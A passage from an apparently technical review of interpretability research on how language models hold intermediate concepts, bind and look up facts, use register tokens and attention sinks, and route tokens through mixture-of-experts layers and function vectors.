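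They also proposed an experiment based on conditioning. People and animals can learn to link two overlapping stimuli without awareness, but when a second or two separates the stimuli, learning the link seems to require conscious access. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last, and the number of unrelated words between them varied. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space harms prediction of the last word when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent.

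Dehaene and Naccache's reservations concern how the brain and the transformer implement a workspace. The theory predicts that some neurons in the brain specialise in workspace activity and have long-range connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else. A transformer also lacks the brain's recurrent loops, although Dehaene and Naccache think that a deep stack of layers, or the cycle of writing a token and reading it back, might partly make up for them.

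The argument for convergence is weaker than a comparison of two measured systems would be, because much of its account of the brain comes from a theory. Butlin and colleagues note that even for humans, the idea of separate modules around a workspace is uncertain and contested.

### What happened in Qwen

Nanda's team built its own Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 short texts. The results were mixed:

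| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Blocks of similar layers | Present but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Swapping the item that the model is about to name | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts across languages | Replicated, both for reading and for swapping |
| Recognising the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
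| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planned rhymes in poetry | Failed |
| Intermediate results in arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions matters most. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggested that the model computes the answer from the intermediate concept. The team found no such difference in Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for "capital city", the model can combine the two in parallel, and swapping "France" is a weak version of swapping "Paris". Nanda attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to possible mistakes by the team or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

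Despite these failures, Nanda considers the core claims replicated and is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. He takes no strong position on whether to call it a "global workspace" and suspects that some of the structural findings may not carry over to other models.

Wang and Reid list clearer results for the same model, from a lens fitted on 1,000 texts. Swaps produced the requested answer on 47 of 90 two-step questions and in 80 of 192 trials that applied different functions to one concept. Claude scored 76 of 192 on a test of the second kind, so this sign of a shared format is about as strong in Qwen. But success counts alone cannot rule out the shortcut that Nanda describes. Qwen also never named the injected concept in 101 trials. The best evidence for broadcast heads in Claude depends on that ability, so the same test would reveal nothing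 in Qwen.

### Models with loops

If loops sustain the workspace in the brain, language models with loops might have a more stable one. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) examined two such models. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times before it produces a token. In these tests, Huginn ran a block of four layers 16 times, with the original input fed back in each time. Both models developed a workspace, but neither stored its contents the way a blackboard does.

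One prompt asked Ouro for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the readout contained only words like "boots" and "footwear". "Italy" appeared in the second loop and remained in the later ones. When Wang and Reid applied the average linear map from the second loop's workspace layers to the third's, the concept did not survive, although both loops contained it, so Ouro had not simply carried the "Italy" vector forward. Because training scored Ouro's prediction at the end of every loop, each loop ends by turning its results into something close to output words, and the next loop works out the concept again. An edit therefore lasts only if the researcher repeats it in every remaining loop.

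Huginn keeps recomputing a concept from the input and retains it for only about two repetitions. At first this looked like storage: when asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, Huginn had "Tokyo" in the readout from the second or third repetition to the last. Wang and Reid then cut off the input halfway through a set of runs. The answer's median rank in the readout fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they replaced the input with a different question, the final answer changed to fit the new question in all 30 trials, even when the switch came after 12 of the 16 repetitions.

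Ouro also provides the best example of competing candidates sharing a workspace. A second prompt asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Wang and Reid counted the places, across layers and token positions, where each word was active. From the second loop onwards, the count for the tempting wrong answer "euro" fell from 259 to 188. The count for "Italy", which leads to the right answer, rose from 177 to 390 over the loops. Ouro correctly answered "lira". This resembles the changing ratings on Hearsay-II's blackboard, although no scheduler chose between the candidates. In Huginn, "Italy" hardly appeared, and the model answered "euro".

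### Forwarding a message or working with it

A broadcast is useful only if the receivers do something with it. He and Wu distinguish receivers that ignore a message, forward it, or combine it with information they already store. In their small workspace models, they traced how receivers combine the two. Swapping in a message about a different person changed which record the receiver looked up in its own memory. Restoring the original lookup undid the effect of the swap in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, and installing the new lookup without the new message reproduced the effect equally often. In a version with three receivers, all three correctly combined the same message with their own records in 84 percent of cases.

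Claude's arithmetic passes the same three-way test, at least in one example. When 63 replaced the intermediate result 21 in "(4+17)*2+7", Claude answered 133, which showed that later layers had continued the calculation with the new number. The answer would have been 49 if those layers had not used the new number, or 63 if they had only forwarded it.

The Mamba models made much less use of their messages. Their running memory holds a fixed number of values, which the model updates at every token. Wang and Reid built a Jacobian lens for this memory. On a question about which country borders the state with the Space Needle, "Seattle" stayed at the top of the readout from one layer's running memory until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it disappeared for several tokens and then returned. The memory also retained more words from an 80-word list, with between 5.9 and 7.5 ranking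 in the top five at some layer, compared with 2.1 in Pythia's residual stream and 0.7 in Qwen's.

Yet swapping concepts in the memory and the residual stream together produced the requested answer on only 6 or 7 of 90 two-step questions. In most of the failures, the model's first word did not change. A stronger editing method made Mamba-2 ready to say the chosen concept in 333 of 335 trials, but on the two-step questions, the models then often just said the concept instead of using it to find the answer. For example, if a question asks for a scientist's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, a model might say "Newton" when the answer should be "Isaac".

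The lack of attention heads is probably not the main reason. Pythia, a transformer of similar size, reached the requested answer on 5 of 90 questions. All these models are weak at the task. Without any edits, Pythia answered 19 of the 90 questions correctly, and the Mamba models answered between 20 and 27.

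## Pointers, registers and lookup by key

A language model might read that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then have to name Bob's city. A workspace that contains only "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand" isn't enough, because it doesn't record who lives where. Programmers have standard ways to store such facts separately and look them up.

In lookup by key, a program stores each value with a key and finds the value by comparing keys. If a table pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, looking up "Bob" returns "Thailand" wherever that entry is in the table. A pointer is a value that stores only the location of another value. Following a pointer that contains the number 2 returns whatever is currently in location 2. A register is a small, fixed storage place that instructions can read from and write to regardless of what it holds.

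Every transformer has a soft form of lookup by key, because attention heads match queries to keys and mix the values. Training determines what the keys encode and what the heads retrieve, but finding the lookup itself in a trained network is no discovery. To have a pointer, a network must compute a vector that specifies a place rather than its contents. If researchers copy that vector into a run on another text, the model should retrieve whatever the new text has in that place. To have a register, a network must store information in some position or direction, with earlier components writing it and later ones depending on it.

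A transformer can't overwrite an earlier token position, because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes how a transformer could still emulate registers by logging every write and using a form of attention that finds the latest record with a given address. If the log records a write of 5 to register 3, then 1 to register 7, then 8 to register 3, looking up register 3 returns 8. The paper proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

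### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches the same abstract label, called a binding identifier, to a person and to that person's country, and a different label to the next pair. They expected it to do so by simple addition, so that the activation for country a in pair k is

f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) the label. Suppose France is (1, 0, 0), Thailand is (0, 1, 0), and the labels are (0, 0, 1) for Alice's pair and (0, 0, −1) for Bob's. The text then produces (1, 0, 1) for France and (0, 1, −1) for Thailand. Exchanging only the labels gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1), so a lookup with Alice's label should now return Thailand.

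Feng and Steinhardt tried this on LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. They used 500 texts to estimate the difference between the labels, then used that difference to swap the labels on the two countries. Accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the labels on the two people had the same effect, and swapping both pairs restored accuracy to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

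The labels also work outside the task they come from. In a version with three people, where guessing gives 33 percent accuracy, the task's own labels gave 88 percent, labels from a task about fruits gave 80, and labels from one about coloured shapes gave 71. Labels from short biographies gave only 47 percent. In one question-answering task, the model binds facts by another method, so binding identifiers are common but not the only solution.

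### One story from reference to retrieval

Matching labels explain how a model keeps facts apart, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces that process in Llama-3-70B and calls the pattern a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, is stored alongside the content to be retrieved, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is stored at a later token. To retrieve the payload, an attention head at the later token matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to that token.

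In one kind of story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. It labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, and answers with two lookbacks. It first uses the labels of Carla and the cup to retrieve the label of the drink that goes with them, "second". It then uses that label as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

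| Information | Location | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the characters and objects | Their own tokens in the story | 20–34 |
| Those labels, with the label of the drink | The token of each drink | 33–38 |
| The label "second", as a pointer | The last token before the answer | 34–52 |
| The word "coffee" | The last token before the answer | After 56 |

To test this, Prakash and colleagues took the vector at the last token from another story, in which Carla came first and the right answer was "tea". When they copied it into the original run after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the first drink in the original one. A vector carrying the answer itself would have produced "tea", so the model passes the test for a pointer.

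Another experiment shows that the pointer must match an address. The researchers added a sentence saying whether one character could see the other, then patched in activations from a story with the opposite sentence. Patching the sentence changed the answer only at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both were patched together. This is the expected result if the sentence held the address and the later tokens held the pointer, since changing only one would break the match.

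Prakash and colleagues suggest that the scheme is useful because a model processes the story before the question. It can store addresses alongside facts that might matter and build a pointer only when a question requires one.

### Longer lists and mixed methods

A label that only has to distinguish first from second is an easy case. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item. A shorter list shows how they told these apart. The original text was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. The other text was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They copied the vector at the last token from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer:

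| What the vector specifies | Answer after copying |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| Name: whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| A direct pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, position almost entirely determined the answer at the start and end of a 20-item list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from items near the right position, so the positional pointer was still present but imprecise. The name and the direct pointer compensated for this imprecision.

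To rule out the possibility that the direct pointer was the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which appears nowhere in the original. Copying the vector no longer produced the second run's answer, but copying it one layer later did. The earlier vector therefore pointed to a word that the original text did not contain, like a software pointer to a location that no longer exists.

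Models need the direct pointer because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can hold a copy of "Tim", which helps the model answer "What does Tim love?" But the position of "Tim" can't hold a copy of "tea", so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model has to find "tea" and then follow a reference back to the name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also predicted the model's whole distribution of answers and scored the predictions from 0 to 1. The mixture of all three methods averaged 0.95. A strict positional account averaged 0.44, below the 0.50 for spreading probability evenly over all items, largely because it puts all the probability on one item. When position alone was used but probability could spread to nearby positions, the score was between 0.69 and 0.84. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar mixtures in nine models, and *Bucketing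 the Good Apples* (2026) confirms that the positional account works at the ends of a list and weakens in the middle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) locates order and names in separate parts of the queries and keys.

The pointer interpretation still holds in a weaker form. Finding an item by name is lookup by key and needs no pointer. The positional signal is a pointer, but unlike a computer's memory address, it loses precision in the middle of a list.

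*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the blur. Zhou measured how the vector at the last token changes when the question switches from one fact to another, averaged the change over many lists, and added the average to runs on new lists of four facts. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the answer at the chosen place in the new list 84 percent of the time, a Gemma model 54 percent and a Llama model 36 percent. Random vectors almost never worked. In lists of up to eight facts, the vectors for later places were closer together, and the closer a place's vector was to its nearest neighbour, the harder it was to steer the model to that place. Merullo and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2, where the regions for list positions got thinner as the list grew.

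These addresses follow the order of the facts, not the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. The vector for a question about Carol was closer to the address for "second" than to the address for "third" in at least 96 percent of cases. A model can also index facts by entity and relation together. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a plane divided into a grid, with one cell for each combination of the two. Moving an activation across a cell boundary changes which attribute the model gives.

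### Changing a stored fact

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies Gemma and Llama models on texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and a later sentence swaps the two. The models leave the original pairs unchanged and apply the swap when they reach the question, whereas a program would normally exchange the contents of two variables. To find what Box R contains, the models redirect the lookup to Box S's original entry and retrieve "sock".

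Oh and Demberg found a group of heads in Gemma-2-9B that does the redirecting. When they copied only these heads' attention pattern from a run in which the answer was in the other place, the score of the item there, "rabbit", rose by 6.79. In a control with new objects in the same places, the score of the new object rose by only 0.26, so the pattern carried an address and hardly any content.

The architecture partly explains this, because the tokens about Box R come before the swap and can't receive information from it. But the model could have recorded the new arrangement at the swap sentence and mostly didn't, so the result resembles a log of changes more than a set of registers.

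Pointers also occur in a model that handles images. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports that the words of a request shape the queries and the parts of the image supply the keys. Patching both the queries and the keys of the relevant attention heads moved the pointer in 95 percent of cases.

### Whether attention makes this inevitable

Attention supplies the comparison of queries with keys, but experiments on two sets of models trained from scratch suggest that it does not supply the labels.

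*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) trained a small transformer on 17-line programs with lines such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", and asked for the value of a variable such as w. At first the model answered with random digits. It then learned to favour the numbers on the first two lines, which was right 56 percent of the time. Much later, it learned to follow the chain of assignments, and accuracy rose above 99.9 percent. It kept the shortcut for programs whose answer was on the first line and used the general method for the rest. The architecture therefore allowed an approach other than following the chain, although the shortcut could not solve the whole task.

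Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data and the architecture. In their main task, "sun moon" should continue with "sun" after the pattern "cat dog cat", and with "moon" after "cat dog dog". They exchanged the average activations for the two patterns and counted how often the answer switched. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, the model learned the task, but only 5 percent of answers switched. With ten patterns, 95 percent did. Two-pattern models also developed the abstract label if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

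On a second task, matching entities with attributes, exchanging the labels changed every answer when any token could play either role in training, but only 44 percent of answers when each token always played the same role. A network made only of MLP layers, with no attention, also reached 100 percent on varied data. Nobody knows how that network carries out the lookup, but attention clearly isn't what forces the labels to appear. Varied data encourage them because a model can't rely on particular words, so binding identifiers are best described as induced.

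### Slots for the current and previous entity

In the lookback story, each drink's token carries labels for one character and one object. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single token can hold information about several characters. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained a probe that could use several encodings of the same trait. The probe's accuracy at identifying the characters' traits, averaged over each character's own description and all later ones, was 30 percent with one encoding, 47 percent with two and 56 percent with four.

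One encoding represents the character being described, and another represents the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these encodings slots, and the two use largely separate directions. When the text describes Alice and then Bob, the "current" slot holds Bob's trait during his description and the "previous" slot holds Alice's.

The model uses the previous slot for only some purposes. Patching it changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?", and adding an opposite trait there made the model more likely to report that two neighbouring characters conflict. But when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, changing Alice's trait in the previous slot on Bob's tokens had almost no effect, because the model used Alice's own tokens instead. The slot is therefore less general than a processor's register, which is available to any instruction that names it.

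This limit affects how models answer questions about sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where "food" belongs to two facts. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance on such questions, and much larger open models often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the test, could usually handle the combined version, but the experiment does not show how they do it.

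### Register tokens in vision transformers

The clearest use of the word "register" comes from image models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reported that in some trained models, a few patches in uninformative areas, such as plain sky, develop unusually long vectors. These vectors contain less information than ordinary ones about the patch's own position and pixels, but more about the whole image. The researchers concluded that the models reuse spare patches for global information. They then trained models with a few extra blank tokens, called registers. In the DINOv2 model with four registers, the long vectors appeared only in the registers.

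The designers supplied these blank tokens, and the model learned to use them during training. This is good evidence that the model needs spare tokens to write to, but weaker evidence that they serve as storage, because the evidence about their contents comes from probes. A stronger test would swap the registers' contents between two images and check whether the output changes to match.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to particular neurons. The researchers imitated registers in an already trained model, without retraining it, by redirecting those neurons' activity to an extra blank token. The location of the long vectors is therefore fairly arbitrary, which is what we would expect if the tokens worked as registers, but also if attention heads used them only as a place to put unwanted attention.

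How common the long vectors are depends partly on how they are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several architectures and counts the longest 2 percent of vectors in each model as outliers. Every model has a longest 2 percent, so the cut-off alone can't show that a model has a separate group of storage tokens.

### Attention sinks

Many attention heads in language models similarly put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one, so the head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant.

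Suppose a head scores the first token 5 and four other tokens 0. The first token gets a weight of about 0.974, and the others share the remaining 0.026. If the value at the first token is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Without the sink, each of the four tokens would get a weight of 0.25, and the head would add the full average of their values. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has unusually small values. Its keys are also small, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the scores remain high.

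Letting an attention head do nothing is useful because attention mixes information from different positions. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention sinks protect a model from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar.

The first token can't store anything about the rest of the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that attention never updates it with information from other tokens, because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. In most vision transformers, by contrast, every patch can attend to every other patch, so a spare patch can collect information about the whole image.

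Sinks that form later in a text could be closer to storage, since what they pass on can depend on the text. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens that attract attention from some of the tokens after them and pass on a common tag. The tagged tokens form visible clusters that persist in deeper layers. But the clusters show only that the tag is present, and a model might carry it through every later layer without using it.

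## Dispatch: how work is sent to experts and attention heads

Dispatch determines which component does the work, whereas a lookup determines what information a component receives. Many of the largest language models have a dispatcher by design, the router of a mixture-of-experts layer. To save computation, the router picks only a few of the layer's alternative MLPs, called experts, for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers but runs only eight per layer for each token, so it can store many more parameters than it has to compute with for that token.

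Dispatch in these models is therefore built in. Training decides what each expert does and which tokens it gets.

### One token and four experts

The router is a matrix W with one row per expert. For a stream vector x, the layer computes

p = softmax(Wx)

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the largest pᵢ

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight. In some models gᵢ is pᵢ, while others rescale the chosen weights to sum to one.

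Suppose there are four experts, k is 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, 1). A token with the vector (2, 1) gets scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which the softmax turns into 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The router picks experts 1 and 2 and rescales their weights to 0.73 and 0.27. Experts 3 and 4 do not run. If expert 1 outputs (1, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2), the layer adds (0.73, 0.54) to the stream.

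This dispatcher sends the token to two performers, where an engineer's would send it to one. The difference may be small in practice. *MoE Lens* (2026) reports that in DeepSeekMoE, which picks six experts per token, the expert with the largest weight led to nearly the same next-token prediction as all six. However, running the model with only that expert made its predictions moderately worse.

Left alone, routers tend to send almost everything to a few experts, and the others never learn much. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing penalty. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version:

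penalty = ‖(average of p over the batch) − 1/E‖²

E is the number of experts, and a batch is the set of tokens the model trains on in one step. If a batch contains two copies of the token above, the average of p is far from an even split of 0.25 per expert, and the penalty is 0.23. If the second token is instead (−2, −1), its probabilities are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. The average is about 0.34 for the first and last experts and 0.16 for the middle two, and the penalty falls to 0.03.

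This penalty can work against having one expert per subject. If a batch contains only mathematics, a router that sends it all to a mathematics expert gets the maximum penalty. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that, for small scores, minimising the penalty makes the router ignore any direction shared by the tokens in a batch. In a small batch, that direction may well represent the subject. They suggest this explains an earlier finding that models trained with balancing over small batches used the same experts for every subject.

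The form of the router seems to matter less than how developers train it. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared two kinds of router in models with 256 experts per layer and found similar specialisation when the rest of the training recipe was the same. Any division of labour in these models therefore comes at least partly from the training recipe.

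### What the early studies found

Despite their name, the experts in the first open models showed little sign of specializing in subjects such as medicine or law. Mistral's developers found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts chosen in their Mixtral model. Researchers who studied another early model, OpenMoE, found that routing depended mostly on the token's identity, regardless of context.

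Neither finding holds for mixture-of-experts models in general. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute the OpenMoE result to insufficient training. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a newer open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming one. The first layer sent the word to mostly the same experts both times, but the overlap shrank steadily in later layers. They also suspect Mixtral is a special case, because its developers probably made its experts by copying the MLP of an ordinary trained model.

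The researchers argue that because the router only multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, two tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Experts therefore specialise in whatever the model already represents as similar, and these groupings need not match the subjects people use. To show this mismatch, they took solutions that 60 different models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Two solutions to the same problem by different writers shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts, roughly as many as two solutions to different problems by the same writer.

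### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Illusion of Specialization* and argue that a "standing committee" of experts handles most of the work in every subject. They gave three models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains, and recorded the router's probabilities at the last token of each question. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked near the top in nearly all the domains. The resulting committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5 percent of the routing weight.

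That maximum comes from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The committee took more than half of the weight in only 10 of that model's 26 mixture-of-experts layers, 5 of 48 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and none of the 16 layers in OLMoE, a small open model. Still, a single expert in Qwen3 with 15 percent of the weight has about 19 times its equal share.

The choice of token is a bigger problem, because multiple-choice questions tend to end in much the same way whatever their subject, and this alone may make the vectors at the last token similar. The researchers repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees of heavily used experts, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers with both results listed, the two committees share one expert in eight layers and none in the other six. The selection rule is strict, so an expert could miss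 the list and still be heavily used, but the results look more like a separate committee for each kind of text than one committee for all text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy fell from 39 percent to 12 percent in an early layer, 9 percent in a middle layer and 3 percent in a late layer, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3 percent to more than a third. The model clearly depends on these experts, but the experiment doesn't show that committee members have a special role. As the researchers acknowledge, they did not suppress equally busy experts from outside the committee for comparison.

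### Specialists in the same model

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, also studied Qwen3-30B-A3B and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the output of a mixture-of-experts layer. That output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so they could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to each active feature. At layer 30, the largest contributor supplied 51 percent of a feature's total on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23 percent. In the three layers they examined, 85 to 93 percent of features had just one or two experts that each accounted for at least a fifth of the contributions.

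A language model then labelled the features and grouped the 128 experts of layer 30. It put 28 under computing, 21 under the form of the text (such as punctuation and document structure) and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. For one expert, 87 percent of the features concerned Java development, compared with 2 percent of features taken from the other experts. Another expert specialised in geometry.

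Wang, Xu and colleagues found a committee of generalists in the same model where Zhuo and colleagues found an expert for Java, perhaps because the two teams counted different things. Zhuo and colleagues count each feature once, however often it occurs. Wang, Xu and colleagues count routing weight, so an expert with one very common job scores highly. At layer 30, the committee consists of experts 116, 65 and 40, and Zhuo and colleagues describe expert 40 as a specialist in competitive programming. If the two teams' layer numbers differ by one, the committee is instead experts 57, 24 and 92, and Zhuo and colleagues describe expert 57 as a specialist in front-end web pages. Either way, an expert with mostly programming features gets a large weight at the end of questions about law and biology.

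This makes sense if the expert does several unrelated jobs. About a fifth of the sampled features of expert 57 had nothing to do with web pages, and a few of those could account for much of its work on exam questions. Recording which of its features are active at those tokens would show whether they do.

### Bundles of small topics

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) provides direct evidence that a single expert does several unrelated jobs. For each expert, it identified the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, then sorted the features from all experts into about 50 groups by meaning. One expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with 16.6 if features were assigned at random. One expert responded both to instructions for the C compiler and to herbs and spices.

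The researchers call this superposed specialisation. Topics that almost never occur together can share an expert without interfering, just as features that are rarely active together can share dimensions. However, the researchers hold the rival view to a very strict standard by expecting a subject expert's features to fall into a single group. A real medical expert would probably cover several of the 50 groups. The comparison with 16.6 is fairer, and it indicates that the experts are only slightly more coherent than random bundles.

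Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, prefer to describe experts by their task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. For most experts, their automatically generated descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 at predicting when the expert was active. Always answering "active" would have scored 0.67, because the expert was active in half of the test examples. Lasy and colleagues tried the same kind of description in a test where always answering "active" scores 0.26, and it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues' own descriptions, which list several topics per expert, scored 0.49. A short label for an expert is evidently informative but leaves a lot out.

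Subjects may line up with groups of neurons inside experts rather than with whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons inside experts by how much they contributed to different kinds of text, such as mathematics, medicine and code. In six models, the top 6.25 percent of neurons overlapped by 58 to 74 percent between two samples of the same kind of text, and by 15 to 24 percent between different kinds. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 21 of the 128 experts in a layer held 83 percent of the neurons that were important only for a given kind of text, and the router favoured those experts for that kind of text. The same experts also held neurons for other subjects.

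Subject affects routing, then, but experts don't each handle a single subject. Lasy and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers removed half of a model's experts while preserving most of its ability to write code, or switched its refusals of unsafe requests on and off through a small set of experts. These results show that the experts contribute to a behaviour, but not that they do nothing else, so anyone who deletes an expert to remove dangerous knowledge should expect to damage unrelated abilities and leave some of the knowledge behind.

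Checking a model's routing on prompts alone could also mislead. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon went to the same experts. Removing 20 of the 32 experts in the last two layers barely affected the model's predictions on prompts. Once the model began writing its answers, the routing diverged and removing those experts had a large effect.

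### Function vectors

An ordinary dense transformer has no router. Every head and neuron runs on every token, even a head that puts all its weight on an attention sink, so a dense network cannot dispatch anything under the strict definition. But something in it has to determine whether "hot" leads to "cold" or "caliente", and researchers have found a compact signal that does this.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd and colleagues gave models prompts with a few examples of a task, such as "tall: short, big: small, hot:", and averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then scrambled the examples to hide the task and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. A few heads did the most to restore the right answer. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the function vector. When the researchers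 added the antonym vector to the residual stream while the model processed a new word without examples, the model often produced that word's antonym.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently found a similar vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with heads known for copying repeated text in 12 models. Learning from examples in the prompt depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been copying heads earlier in training.

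Replacing "France" with "China" in Claude's J-space changed what an operation applied to, whereas a function vector changes the operation itself. A program could use a code for the operation to choose which subroutine to call, or pass that code to a single routine as another argument. In *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of networks with separate modules, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues make the same distinction between a routing function, which selects the active modules, and extra input to a function that all tasks share. Hendel and colleagues describe their vector in the second way, as a parameter that adjusts what the transformer computes. Both descriptions may be wrong, and the vector may just make certain output words more likely.

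Removing the components that a task depends on would distinguish these interpretations. The two tasks should use the same input words and require the same sort of answer, so that differences in vocabulary aren't mistaken for differences in mechanism. Finding antonyms and finding synonyms would be suitable tasks, since "hot" gives "cold" in the first and "warm" in the second. For each task, a researcher would add its function vector, find the later heads and neurons that matter most for the right answer, remove them, and test both tasks.

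| If the vector... | Removing the antonym components | Adding the antonym vector to different words |
|---|---|---|
| selects components (dispatch in a loose sense) | harms antonyms much more than synonyms | gives each word's antonym |
| is an argument to a shared computation | harms both about equally | gives each word's antonym |
| only favours certain output words | may harm either | gives much the same words each time |

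Removing the synonym components must produce the reverse result, because a difference in one direction could mean only that one task is more fragile. Some components will matter for both tasks, since both require the model to recognise "hot". Todd and colleagues' results already count against the last row, because one vector produced different, appropriate answers for different words. They also tried to rebuild function vectors from the output words that the vectors make more likely, and the copies did not work as well.

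A mixture-of-experts model would allow a cleaner test, because its dispatcher, the router, is visible. In the four-expert example, adding a function vector of (−1.5, 1) to the token would change the scores to 0.5, 2, 3.5 and 1.5, so the router would pick experts 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. A researcher could add the vector but force the model to keep using experts 1 and 2, then leave the vector out and force it to use experts 2 and 3. If the model still performs the task only in the first case, the vector works as an argument, and if only in the second, it works by dispatch.

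I can't judge this precisely, but one result slightly favours reading the function vector as an argument. Todd and colleagues could sometimes add function vectors together to get a combined task, which is easier to explain if later layers use the vector as a quantity than if it selects one routine from a list.

### Learning the modules and the routes together

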